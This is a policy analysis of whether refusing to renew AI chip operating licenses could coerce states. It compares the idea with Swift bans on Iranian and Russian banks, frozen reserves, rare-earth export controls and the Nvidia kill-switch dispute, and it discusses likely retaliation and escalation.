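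Suppose losing its chips would cost a state $20 billion, and it expects an 80% chance of losing them if it refuses the issuer's demand. If it sees only a 10% chance of losing them after complying, it should accept a concession costing up to $14 billion. That limit falls to $4 billion if it puts the chance at 60%. An issuer with a reputation for breaking its word would therefore win much smaller concessions with the same threat.

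The issuer would therefore have to say what it wanted, what evidence it would accept and when the licenses would resume. It could sign the new licenses in advance and leave them with a neutral state, which would release them once inspectors confirmed that the target had complied. India knew what the United States wanted, but opening every nuclear facility to inspection would have ended its freedom to build weapons in secret, so K was very high. Ukraine faced a demand it could meet, and it began receiving intelligence again the day it agreed.

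Other suppliers reduce D, so a group of senders may do better than one acting alone. Morgan and colleagues find that, on the strict definition of success, 51% of sanctions by several senders succeeded, compared with 31% of those by a single sender. For chips, the group would have to include the countries whose companies could sell or rent replacements.

The cost to the sender affects q, because a target will doubt a threat that would hurt the sender badly. Carter's reluctance and the two-vote margin in the Senate gave India good reason to think that the United States might relent. Hufbauer and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the 1988 American sanctions against Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega. The Reagan administration wanted to remove him without ruining Panama's economy, so it imposed the sanctions gradually and then weakened them with exemptions. The sanctions failed, and the United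 States later used military force. Governments refusing AI licenses would face the same pressure to relent from cloud companies and the businesses that depend on them.

Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose sanctions with full force from the start. Staggered 90-day licenses would instead run out gradually, which could weaken the pressure but would also give the target some weeks to comply before most of the damage was done. Weekly licenses would be closer to their advice but would leave much less time for talks.

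### A state that rents computing power

Some states depend mainly on chips in other countries' data centers. A threat to cut them off would be credible, because the cloud company could close their accounts within hours, as Microsoft did with Nayara, and lose only those customers. But closing accounts doesn't require operating licenses. Refusing to renew the licenses for the company's chips would be slower and would also hurt its other customers.

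Licenses would matter if the cloud company refused to close the account. The issuer could then threaten not to renew the licenses for the company's own chips, which might persuade it to drop the customer. But the sanction would then fall partly on a third country, whose government might resent being drawn into a dispute between other states. The target could also move to another cloud company, unless the main providers acted together.

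### A state that owns imported chips

Non-renewal would add the most to other restrictions when a state already owned many covered chips. An export ban could not stop those chips from running, and neither could closing the state's cloud accounts in other countries. If the state had few reserve licenses and nowhere else to get computing power, it could lose most of its AI services within a few months.

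But the states most likely to own such chips would be friendly to the issuer, because hostile states would try to avoid them. Hufbauer and colleagues found that friendly targets were more likely to give in. In disputes over "other major policy changes", sanctions succeeded in 56% of cases where relations had been cordial, 29% where they had been neutral and none where they had been hostile. An issuer might therefore have real power over allies, which it would rarely want to punish, and very little over rivals.

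Even an ally might hesitate to buy chips on these terms. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, describes the ability to disable chips remotely as an enormous transfer of power to the United States. He draws a comparison with European fears about the American F-35 fighter jet, which has no secret off switch but depends on maintenance, software updates and intelligence that the United States could withhold. With licensed chips, the dependence would be built into the design, and the buyer would be reminded of it at every renewal. A buyer might insist on a treaty limiting the reasons for refusing renewal, which would reduce the issuer's leverage but make the chips easier to sell.

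### A state that makes its own chips

Refusing to renew licenses cannot affect a state's chips if they have no licensing mechanism. China is the main example because it makes its own AI chips, though in 2025 it was still far from self-sufficient. Rhodium Group reports that estimates of Huawei's AI chip output for that year ranged from 200,000 to more than 700,000, while Nvidia shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips in roughly the first half. American export controls on chipmaking equipment could keep Huawei's output down, but they don't depend on operating licenses.

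China also uses imported chips and rents computing power abroad, so a single state can belong to all three groups. If 20% of a state's computing power came from covered chips and the rest from its own chips, even a perfectly enforced refusal would leave it with 80%. The loss might matter if the state were racing to finish one very large training run and needed every chip it had, but it would do little to stop the state from running finished models for its army or intelligence services.

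## What do cut-offs from financial networks show?

Governments have had Iranian and Russian banks cut off from Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, several times since 2012. Like mass non-renewal, a Swift ban ends a service that the target already depends on. The bans took effect within days, but so many other sanctions came with them that it is very hard to tell how much harm the bans did on their own. The banks also had slower ways to send the same messages, whereas a covered chip can't compute at all without an operating license.

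### What Swift does

When an importer pays a foreign supplier, its bank can send an instruction through Swift that names the payer, the recipient and the amount. The money moves separately, when the two banks adjust the balances in accounts they hold with each other or with a third bank that serves both, known as a correspondent bank. Swift holds none of the money and describes itself as only a messaging service, with no control over the transactions.

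A bank without Swift could send the same instruction by email or telex. But the receiving bank would have to check that the message was genuine, and staff might have to retype it into their own system. Swift is valuable because it does this automatically for almost every bank in the world.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how Swift began. In the early 1970s banks relied on public telegram and telex services, which were slow and insecure. The New York bank now called Citibank developed a replacement and hoped to sell it to the others. Its competitors worried about depending on a rival's system, so European and American banks founded Swift as a cooperative in 1973. They put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London, which is why Belgian and European Union law governs the network today.

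Swift connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. The central banks of the large Western economies and Japan oversee it, led by Belgium's. In 2012 they set up a wider forum that included the central banks of Russia and China, but only to share information about the oversight. The Bank of Russia's seat there gave it no power to stop the disconnection of Russian banks in 2022.

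### How a hub becomes a weapon

Farrell and Newman use Swift as a main example of "weaponized interdependence". Trade and finance tend to run through a few hubs because each new user makes a hub more useful to the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect", or shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea more generally as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

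Besides authority over the hub, a state needs laws and agencies that let it order a cut-off. Farrell and Newman contrast finance with the internet. Much of the world's internet traffic passes through American companies, and the United States can make them hand over data. But it has no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off.

Governments sought Swift's records long before they cut anyone off from the network. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked for access, and Swift refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data. The demand was especially hard to resist because Swift kept a complete copy of its records at a data center in Virginia, and Swift secretly supplied the Treasury with data for several years.

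An issuer of operating licenses could both monitor chip owners and cut them off. It could see from meter readings and attestations how many chips an owner was running and how heavily it was using them, though it would probably stop receiving this information once it refused to renew the owner's license.

### Iran in 2012, under European law

In January 2012 an American pressure group, United Against Nuclear Iran, wrote to Swift accusing Iran of using the network to finance its nuclear programme. On February 2 the US Senate Banking Committee approved language that would have let the government impose sanctions on Swift itself.

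Six weeks later, on March 15, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) banned the supply of "specialised financial messaging services" to Iranian people and organisations already on the EU's asset-freeze list. Swift (2012) announced the same day that it would comply, and the disconnection took effect on March 17 at 16:00 GMT. Swift's chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented".

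Accounts differ on how many banks lost access to Swift. FDD (2018), a Washington think tank that favours tough sanctions on Iran, counts the central bank and 15 others, while a newspaper headline that Farrell and Newman cite puts the total as high as 30. FDD adds that the ban reached 13 of the 24 commercial banks that the United States had blacklisted, and that Swift left the other 11 connected.

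Finextra's *In unprecedented step Swift cuts off Iranian banks* reports that 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian entities used Swift more than two million times in 2010. Reconnecting the banks became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear negotiations, and the July 2015 agreement promised to lift the ban.

Reconnecting Iran's banks to Swift followed a set order of steps. The European Union passed the necessary legislation in October 2015, but it would take effect only after international inspectors confirmed that Iran had carried out its nuclear commitments. Swift (2015) explained that banks removed from the sanctions list could then rejoin after its normal administrative and technical checks, while banks still on the list would stay disconnected. The inspectors confirmed Iran's compliance in January 2016. On February 18, MEED's *Iranian banks reconnect to Swift* (2016) reported that, according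 to Iran's central bank, all the banks no longer under sanctions had reconnected, though some of their foreign branches had not.

### Iran in 2018, under American pressure

President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement in May 2018. The European Union wanted to preserve it, so this time no European law required Swift to disconnect anyone.

On November 2, 2018, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that Swift would face American sanctions if it served certain blacklisted Iranian banks, and that it must disconnect them "as soon as technologically feasible" (Iran Watch, *Briefing on Iran Sanctions*, 2018). The legal basis was section 220 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act, a US law from 2012. According to OFAC (2018), the Treasury office that runs sanctions, it allowed penalties on companies that provided messaging services to Iran's central bank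 or to banks linked to terrorism or weapons programmes.

Swift gave in to the American threat and suspended some Iranian banks on November 5, the day the Treasury blacklisted 50 Iranian banks. The European Union had tried to prevent this with a "blocking statute", a law that forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018). Swift said it had suspended the banks to protect the stability of the global financial system, without mentioning the American threat, and it still calls the decision "regrettable".

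That explanation is hard to reconcile with Swift's account of its duties. Swift says it has no authority to make sanctions decisions, and that as a Belgian company it must follow European law and can't choose which country's sanctions to apply. Yet in 2018 it did what American law required, against the wishes of the European Union. Most of the banks that own Swift need access to dollars, and Mnuchin had warned that any institution evading the sanctions risked losing access to the American financial system.

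The episode also complicates Farrell and Newman's argument. They thought the United States and its allies could shut others out of Swift as long as they agreed with each other, but that the United States might have struggled to do it alone in 2012 if Europe had opposed it. By 2018 the American threat was enough, even though the allies objected.

### Russia from March 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and Western governments announced two or three days later that they would remove some Russian banks from Swift. *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022), adopted on March 1, banned providing financial messaging services such as Swift's to seven banks from March 12, including VTB, Russia's second-largest. The ban also covered any organisation in Russia more than half owned by one of the seven.

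Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank were not on the list. The regulation contains no explanation, but European countries were still buying Russian gas and oil, and these two banks handled most of the payments. Sberbank kept its access until June, when the European Union's sixth package of sanctions took effect. Swift disconnected more Russian banks in March and July 2025.

In July 2025 the European Union also extended the messaging ban into a ban on all transactions between European companies and the listed banks. Previously, a company could still deal with a bank that had lost only its Swift access, provided no other sanction forbade it. The change suggests that European governments no longer thought blocking messages was enough.

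### The frozen reserves

In the same days of February 2022, Western governments also blocked the Russian central bank from using about $300 billion of its foreign reserves, roughly half the total. This measure works differently from the Swift ban, though news reports often treated the two as one. The reserves were mostly bonds and deposits held by Western institutions, such as the Belgian settlement company Euroclear. Russia still owns them, but the institutions holding them are not allowed to carry out its orders to sell or move them.

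The Bank of Russia couldn't get around the freeze by using another messaging system, because Euroclear would have to refuse its order even if it came by email. The freeze resembles mass non-renewal more closely than the Swift ban does, because under both the freeze and non-renewal, a state owns something valuable that it can't use.

Russia's frozen reserves were abroad, out of its reach, whereas chips that had stopped for lack of a license would be in the target's own buildings, where its engineers could spend years trying to make them work again. The reserves also keep most of their value while frozen, but chips become outdated as newer ones are released.

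### How much harm did the Swift bans do?

The effect of a Swift ban is hard to measure when the banks are already under other sanctions. The preamble to the Russian regulation says that the banks it names were already under sanctions from the European Union or its partners. JD Supra (2022) reports that all seven were on Western asset-freeze lists, which already barred most business with them. A French bank that was forbidden to deal with VTB lost no further business when VTB left Swift. The ban's additional effect was mainly on VTB's business with banks in countries that had imposed no sanctions, such as India or Turkey, and those banks could look for another way to exchange messages.

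The timing in Russia also points to the other measures. On February 28, 2022, as the rouble fell, the Bank of Russia raised its main interest rate from 9.5% to 20%. No bank lost its Swift access until 12 days later. Announcing the ban may have added to the panic, but the freeze had immediately taken away much of the foreign money the central bank could have used to support the rouble.

All the sanctions together did less damage than many forecasters expected. Russia's economy shrank by a percent or two in 2022 and grew in 2023, helped by high energy prices and war spending. We can't isolate the Swift ban's effect from these figures, but they make it hard to believe that cutting off some Russian banks was devastating. Farrell and Newman quote a 2017 article that compares disconnection from Swift to crossing the nuclear threshold, a comparison that now looks exaggerated, at least for a partial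 ban.

The effects of the Iranian cut-offs are no easier to separate from those of other pressure. European governments agreed to stop buying Iranian oil in January 2012, two months before the first ban. In 2018 much of the damage came before Swift acted. Iran Watch's *Press Availability with Secretary of Treasury Steven T. Mnuchin* (2018) records Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's claim, on the day of the suspension, that more than 100 companies had already left Iran or cancelled plans there and that buyers had cut their purchases of Iranian oil by over a million barrels a day. Pompeo had an obvious interest in presenting the campaign as a success. Even if his figures are right, a suspension announced that day can't have caused those losses, although fear of it might have contributed.

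The United States also restricted how Iran could spend what it still earned. Buyers had to keep all payments for Iranian oil in accounts outside Iran. Iran could use the money only for humanitarian goods or permitted trade with the buyer's country, and a working Swift connection would not have lifted these limits.

Iran treated reconnection to Swift as important, which suggests that the 2012 ban hurt. But the agreement that restored access also lifted other sanctions, so nobody can say what Iran would have conceded for Swift access alone.

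### Slower routes and rival networks

The simplest way around a partial ban is to use a bank that is still connected. Russia had roughly 300 Swift users, and the first ban named seven banks. A company with an account at VTB, one of the seven, could open one at an unlisted bank and keep paying its foreign suppliers. Foreign partners could also agree to be paid in roubles or yuan, which avoids the correspondent banks in New York that handle dollars.

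A rival network takes longer to build. IESE Insight, a Spanish business school's publication, traces two such networks to earlier sanctions. Russia's central bank began developing its own messaging system, SPFS, in 2014, when Western politicians threatened to exclude Russia from Swift over its annexation of Crimea, and the system started operating in 2017. China created CIPS, a system for international payments in yuan, in 2012 after Iran was first banned from Swift, and launched it in 2015.

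SPFS lets Russian banks send messages to one another without Swift, so the Western bans could not halt payments inside Russia. It is less useful abroad, because a foreign bank has to join before it can receive the messages. Since June 2024 the European Union has banned its banks outside Russia from using SPFS, and in November 2024 OFAC warned banks everywhere that joining could expose them to American sanctions.

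CIPS has a much larger economy behind it, and Chinese banks are its main users. Its growth is a poor measure of sanctions evasion, since a German company may use it simply to pay a Chinese supplier in yuan. But every bank that joins for ordinary business can also be reached through a route that Western governments don't control.

A substitute can fail even with political backing. In 2018 the European Union planned a "special purpose vehicle" that would let European companies trade with Iran despite American sanctions. DW's *SWIFT slows Trump's Iran sanctions* reported that it would be only "symbolically" ready that November. U.S. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin predicted that no significant transactions would pass through it. It completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. Most large European companies did more business with the United States than with Iran and would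 not risk using it.

### If the same orders had gone to a license issuer

A Swift ban takes full effect faster than mass non-renewal of 90-day licenses would. Iranian banks lost access to Swift two days after the European decision of 2012, and Russian banks lost it 11 days after the regulation of 2022. In the example fleet of 100,000 chips with staggered 90-day licenses and no reserves, about 2,200 chips would stop after two days and 12,200 after 11 days. With weekly licenses, about 28,600 would stop after two days and all of them within a week.

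The order reverses over a longer period. A bank cut off from Swift suffers most in the first weeks, then recovers part of its business as it finds other routes. The chip owner loses little at first and more each day, until the whole example fleet is off on day 90. An issuer that judged a refusal by its first month, as observers often judge a Swift ban, would underestimate the later losses.

Exemptions would also work differently for chips than for banks. Any bank that stays on the network can take over payments for those that have left, and sending more messages costs very little, so leaving one large Russian bank connected could preserve far more than that bank's usual share of payments. An exempt chip has a fixed capacity. If the issuer kept renewing licenses for 5% of a state's covered chips so that hospitals could use them, the state could misuse those chips, but it would keep at most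 5% of its covered computing power.

Governments often make exemptions to financial sanctions to protect themselves. When European governments cut Russian banks off from Swift, they spared the two through which they paid for energy. In 2018 the United States let eight buyers, including China, India and Japan, keep importing some Iranian oil temporarily, partly to keep the oil market well supplied. An issuer of chip licenses would face similar requests, and if it decided on exemptions only after ordering a stop to renewals, those with the most influence would probably get them first.

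A country that refused to renew chip licenses would have less to protect than one that cuts banks off from Swift. When a Russian bank loses access to Swift, a German company that needs to pay it is affected immediately, whereas stopping a chip in Russia doesn't interfere with chips in Germany. Foreign customers who rented the stopped chips would suffer, and manufacturers would lose future sales, but the country refusing renewal might face no deterrent comparable to Europe's need for Russian gas.

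Both measures are technically easy to reverse. Swift needed about a month to reconnect the Iranian banks, and an issuer could sign new licenses in a day. The politics took much longer in Iran's case. Swift reconnected the banks seven months after the nuclear agreement and almost four years after disconnecting them. A delay like that would do more harm with chips. If the world's computing power doubled every year, as in the earlier example, a fleet that stood idle for four years would come back with about a sixteenth of its former share. A promise to renew the licenses would therefore be worth less to the target the longer the dispute went on.

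The Iranian agreement offers a useful model for ending a refusal. The European Union passed the legislation to lift its sanctions beforehand and made it take effect only after a finding by outside inspectors, so Iran knew what would reconnect its banks. Licenses signed in advance and left with a neutral state would give a target the same assurance. But such a promise has limits. The United States withdrew from the agreement two years after the banks had reconnected, and in September 2025 the European Union restored its own nuclear sanctions on Iran. Mondaq's *UN and EU reimpose sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism* lists asset freezes on Iran's central bank and major commercial banks among the restored sanctions.

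### Who really controls the hub

The events of 2018 suggest that an issuer's legal location would not protect it from pressure by other states. Suppose a treaty placed the issuer in Switzerland and allowed it to refuse renewals only for listed reasons. A powerful state could still threaten to cut the issuer off from banks, software or chip manufacturers unless it stopped signing licenses for a third country. The treaty could forbid the issuer to comply, but the European blocking statute did roughly the same, and Swift complied anyway.

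Operating licenses would make this kind of pressure easier to apply. The United States had to force Swift to act in 2018 because the Iranian banks would otherwise have stayed connected, whereas chips would stop working if a license issuer did nothing. An intimidated issuer could cause a mass non-renewal just by delaying, perhaps while its lawyers considered the threat. To resist, it would have to keep signing licenses every day under threat of sanctions.

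### Where a chip is not like a bank

Banks stay with Swift because they would gain little by moving to a rival network until the banks they deal with moved too. Farrell and Newman give this as a reason why established hubs are so hard to replace. A licensed chip, by contrast, works whether or not other owners have licenses. A state can therefore replace licensed chips one data center at a time, without waiting for other countries to switch, and each unlicensed chip is useful from the day it is installed. Switching would still take work, since developers have written a great deal of software for Nvidia's chips in particular.

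A state cut off from licenses would thus be worse off than a bank cut off from Swift in the short run, but possibly better off over many years. A bank can use email as a stopgap, but the state would have nothing similar once its chips stopped. It could still end its dependence without persuading others to join a new system, as long as it could make or buy enough other chips. That may take longer than building a messaging system like SPFS, which is essentially software, because advanced chips need factories and machines that few companies can supply.

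Buyers would also know from the start that their chip licenses might not be renewed, so cautious states could refuse licensed chips before they came to depend on them. Banks, by contrast, joined Swift for convenience. They had built their operations around it by 2012, when it first disconnected a country's banks because of sanctions, 35 years after its first message.

Threats to refuse operating licenses would encourage states to develop substitutes, as threats to cut off access to financial networks have. Russia began SPFS after Western governments made a threat they didn't carry out for eight years, and China created CIPS after watching what happened to Iran. Farrell and Newman mention an older example. Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication. A government that threatened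 to refuse licenses over a minor dispute could push many states towards unlicensed chips, including states it had never threatened. In a serious emergency years later, far fewer chips might then depend on its licenses.

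## How might the target retaliate, and could the dispute escalate?

A government that lost its licenses would probably retaliate where it was strongest, which for China means raw materials and trade. It could also go to court, seize foreign property, hack the issuer or use force. Of these, only a hack that stole the issuer's signing key would restart the chips. The rest would work only if they did enough harm to make the issuer give in. A cautious government might also act years before any crisis, by buying chips that need no license.

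### Lawsuits and seized property

Legal protest is easy but rarely achieves anything quickly. In December 2022 China challenged American chip export controls at the World Trade Organization. The United States replied that the WTO should not judge questions of national security. A ruling might not have settled the dispute anyway, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

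A court in the target's own country would be quicker and more sympathetic to the target. It could order the issuer to sign new licenses, but it couldn't sign them itself without the private key. It could also award damages, which the state could collect from any of the issuer's property within its reach. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government freeze the property of organisations that help to impose foreign sanctions, and lets Chinese companies sue those that carry them out.

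Russia used similar tactics after Western governments froze its central bank's reserves. In April 2023 it took control of the Russian businesses of the energy companies Fortum, from Finland, and Uniper, from Germany, and that July it did the same to Danone and Carlsberg. In December 2025 its central bank sued Euroclear in a Moscow court. The seizures cost the companies a great deal, but Western governments did not release the reserves.

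An issuer with one office and a few servers would own almost nothing worth seizing, so the target would retaliate against chip makers, cloud companies and unrelated businesses from the issuer's home country. Chips seized from an American cloud company would be worth little, since the issuer could refuse to renew their licenses too. A seized car factory, such as Tesla's in Shanghai, would keep its value, and the company that lost it would have a strong reason to lobby Washington for a settlement.

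### Rare earths

China has already used its control of minerals to respond to American chip policy. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that many observers saw the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's expanded chip controls. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in strong permanent magnets and in some materials that chip factories need. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began to require export licenses for seven of them. A shortage of magnets closed a Ford factory in Chicago for a week that May.

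On October 9, 2025, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, went much further and claimed authority over goods made outside China. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) applied to certain magnets, to "targets" (metal blocks that factories use to coat surfaces with thin films) and to parts containing the magnets. A foreign company would need China's permission to export such a part if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of its value, or $10 of a $10,000 component. MOFCOM would in principle refuse all military users. It would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips, for the machines that make them, and for AI research with possible military uses.

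The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the terms China used against the United States resemble American export rules, which apply to some foreign goods because they contain American parts or depend on American technology.

The rules for goods made abroad were due to start on December 1, 2025, but they never did. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October, and in November China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States dropped the tariff threat and suspended, also for a year, a new rule that would have extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China had therefore won a concession on American export controls within about a month, but the two governments were bargaining over so much else that nobody can say how much the rare earth controls contributed to it.

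An issuer that refused licenses to China would have to expect a similar response, and the damage could come about as quickly. If China withheld materials, finished machines would keep running, but new production would stop once factories used up their stocks. If factories in the issuer's country held 60 days' worth of magnets, an illustrative figure, they would run out a month before the last chip on a 90-day license stopped. The 0.1% rule would also hurt companies in countries that took no part in the refusal, and their governments might press the issuer to relent.

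### After the leaders met in November 2026

The two governments are still bargaining over the same measures. On November 9, 2026, China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls, but only until January 10, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A week later the United States announced its rule against Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers. MOFCOM promised countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

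Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the American rule took effect. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly, hour-long meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that the official Chinese summary mentioned neither chip controls nor rare earths, and that rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025.

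Five days after the meeting, China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to January 27, 2027. The next day, according to Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China*, Washington proposed a 20% tariff on many Chinese goods. The tariff might begin in February or March and could rise to 40% if talks fail. China has since announced that it will require export licenses for some walking robots and their parts from December 29, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* on the German investor site aktiencheck.de. The leaders plan to meet again in Miami on December 14 and 15.

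So far, China has not brought back its suspended mineral controls in response to the chip rule, but it can do so without announcing anything new. A two-month suspension works much like a short operating license. If MOFCOM says nothing on January 10, the controls return, and American manufacturers have to plan for that possibility every time the date approaches. China also still requires ordinary export licenses during the suspension and still bans exports to American military users, so it can slow shipments without formally ending the truce.

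### Attacking the issuer

Anyone with the issuer's private key could sign valid licenses for the target's chips. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials and get into customers' email accounts. An American government review found that the hackers had read the mail of more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, and that Microsoft still didn't know how they had obtained the key.

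The theft of a license key would be harder to repair than the theft of Microsoft's key, which Microsoft could stop its own servers from accepting. The issuer could change the key a chip accepts only if the chip's owner installed an update, and an owner who could forge unlimited licenses would refuse. Requiring signatures from several keyholders would make the theft more difficult.

The target could instead try to stop the issuer from signing licenses. This wouldn't turn its own chips back on, but everyone else's, including those of the issuer's allies, would stop as their licenses ran out. With its own chips already off, the target would have nothing more to lose from the issuer's collapse. It could also make the attack look like an ordinary breakdown. The issuer might then spend days working out whether it had been attacked, and if its allies were using weekly licenses, some could expire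 in that time.

Bombing the issuer would not restart the chips either, and if it destroyed every copy of the key, it would make the shutdown permanent. A government that used force would more likely be trying to punish its rival, or to destroy the rival's data centers so that neither side had an advantage. Few governments would risk war with a nuclear power over lost cloud services, but they might if they believed the refusal was the first step in an attack or would leave them permanently weaker.

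### Time to bargain, or a deadline

Because 90-day licenses run out gradually, the two sides have time to negotiate, but the target also knows how long it has left. If it is going to act at all, it would do better to act early.

Japan faced a similar calculation in July 1941, when the United States froze Japanese assets in response to Japan's occupation of southern Indochina. The freeze soon became an oil embargo. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from America. It had stocks for roughly two years, or about 18 months if it went to war, and its navy argued that waiting would only leave it with less fuel to fight with. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months after the embargo began, rather than keep bargaining while its stocks lasted. The embargo wasn't the only cause, since Japan was already fighting in China and wanted to control South-East Asia.

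The target would be under the most pressure if its armed forces used covered chips, for example to analyse satellite images, direct air defences or detect cyberattacks. Its defences would weaken on a known schedule as the licenses ran out, and its generals couldn't be sure that the issuer's country wouldn't take advantage. Reserving the last working chips for the army would only postpone the problem, and the government could face both military alarm and public anger over lost civilian services within the same three months.

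The issuer could promise to keep renewing military licenses, but it would have to know which chips the army used, and no army would want to reveal that. The issuer could more easily reduce the pressure by signing one-week licenses for as long as negotiations continued, so that the target lost nothing by talking for another week. Japan received no such offer, and its fuel ran down whether or not its diplomats were making progress.

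A well-run army would probably keep its most important systems off licensed chips. The danger is that its commanders may not realise some systems depend on those chips, for instance because a contractor rents computing power from a commercial data center.

### The kill switch Nvidia denied having

China's dispute with Nvidia in the summer of 2025 suggests how a government might react long before anyone refuses it a license. On July 31, soon after the United States agreed to let sales of the H20 chip resume, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the chip. It noted that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to carry tracking functions, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature.

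Nvidia immediately denied the Chinese regulator's accusation that the H20 had a backdoor. On August 5 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have any. He argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit a hidden control, and he also opposed the American proposals for such controls. The regulator published no evidence for its accusation.

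Despite the denial, Chinese officials that month discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. In November Reuters reported that the government had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips.

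Fear of a kill switch doesn't explain all of this. China had wanted its own chip industry for years, American export controls had given it another reason to build one, and a security investigation was a convenient way to steer customers towards Huawei. But the dispute began over a bill that Congress hadn't passed, about tracking chips rather than disabling them. If the chips had needed operating licenses, Nvidia could not have denied that they had a kill switch. It would have had to tell Chinese customers about the switch and ask them to trust whoever controlled it.

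### How the power to refuse could use itself up

If the threat of refusal drives customers away, the issuing government loses influence each time a data center buys unlicensed chips instead. Suppose all of a rival state's chips need licenses, its total computing power doubles every year, and it keeps every old chip. If it buys only unlicensed chips from now on, licensed chips will provide half its computing power after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. If licensed chips provide half of the computing power it adds, their share of the total will still be 56% after three years. A government that needs its rival to stay dependent for a decade could therefore lose most of its influence within a few years.

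China can't yet replace foreign chips at that rate. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China's leading AI companies still depend on Nvidia, especially for the most intensive stages of training, and that the country is at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. When the American rule on foreign data centers came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

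Chinese replacements for Nvidia chips are improving, though. The same Hindustan Times article cites unnamed sources who say DeepSeek is training its next main model, V5, on Huawei chips. If that succeeds, China will have shown that it can train a leading model without Nvidia. In September, Alibaba's chief executive called the company's own Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal* that China's main spy agency has set up a team to help companies obtain or smuggle chips, and that American controls may lead China to speed up its push for self-reliance.

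Existing American policy also leaves fewer licenses for an issuer to refuse to renew. CNA cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips in foreign data centers could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Those are the chips an American issuer could most plausibly have controlled through licenses, because their owners buy openly from American companies. The new rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from using them.

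China's threat to restrict rare earths also gives its target a reason to find other suppliers. After the shortages of 2025, the American defence department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Members of Pax Silica, an American-led programme, are trying to reduce their dependence on Chinese minerals, according to Business Today. From January 1, 2027, American defence contractors may no longer buy Chinese magnets, according to *US-China-Handelsfrieden* on aktiencheck.de. China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets in the first eight months of 2026, but only 9.6% went to the United States, the lowest share in the series. That figure understates American dependence because it leaves out magnets inside imported cars and machines. A mine or magnet factory takes years to build, so China's threat should stay powerful for some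 time.

An issuer might accept this loss of influence if its real aim was to slow a rival down, because a state that gives up better foreign chips for worse domestic ones is held back for as long as it uses them. Slowing the rival would not make up for the lost influence if the licenses were meant to allow an emergency pause.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect governments to threaten one another's AI projects whether or not chips need licenses. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that rivals would sabotage a state's AI project if it came close to building an AI powerful enough to dominate them, and might also do so if they feared the state would lose control of its AI. The sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing a data center. Because every major power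 would expect this, none would dare make a final push to build such an AI. They think the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim would destroy the attacker. Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, whereas a saboteur would have to act before the rival finished its AI, relying on intelligence about what was happening inside a data center. Sabotage would be useless if it came too late, and could start a war if the intelligence was wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree on escalation ladders, meaning clear steps from mild responses to severe ones. They also want states to build data centers far from cities and let others see more of what happens inside them.

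In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that operating licenses could provide a "less explosive" version of MAIM. Each group of states would be able to disable much of the others' AI computing power by withholding licenses. Aarne and Petrie don't expect anyone to use this ability regularly. Its purpose would be to give states that had fallen behind a way to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

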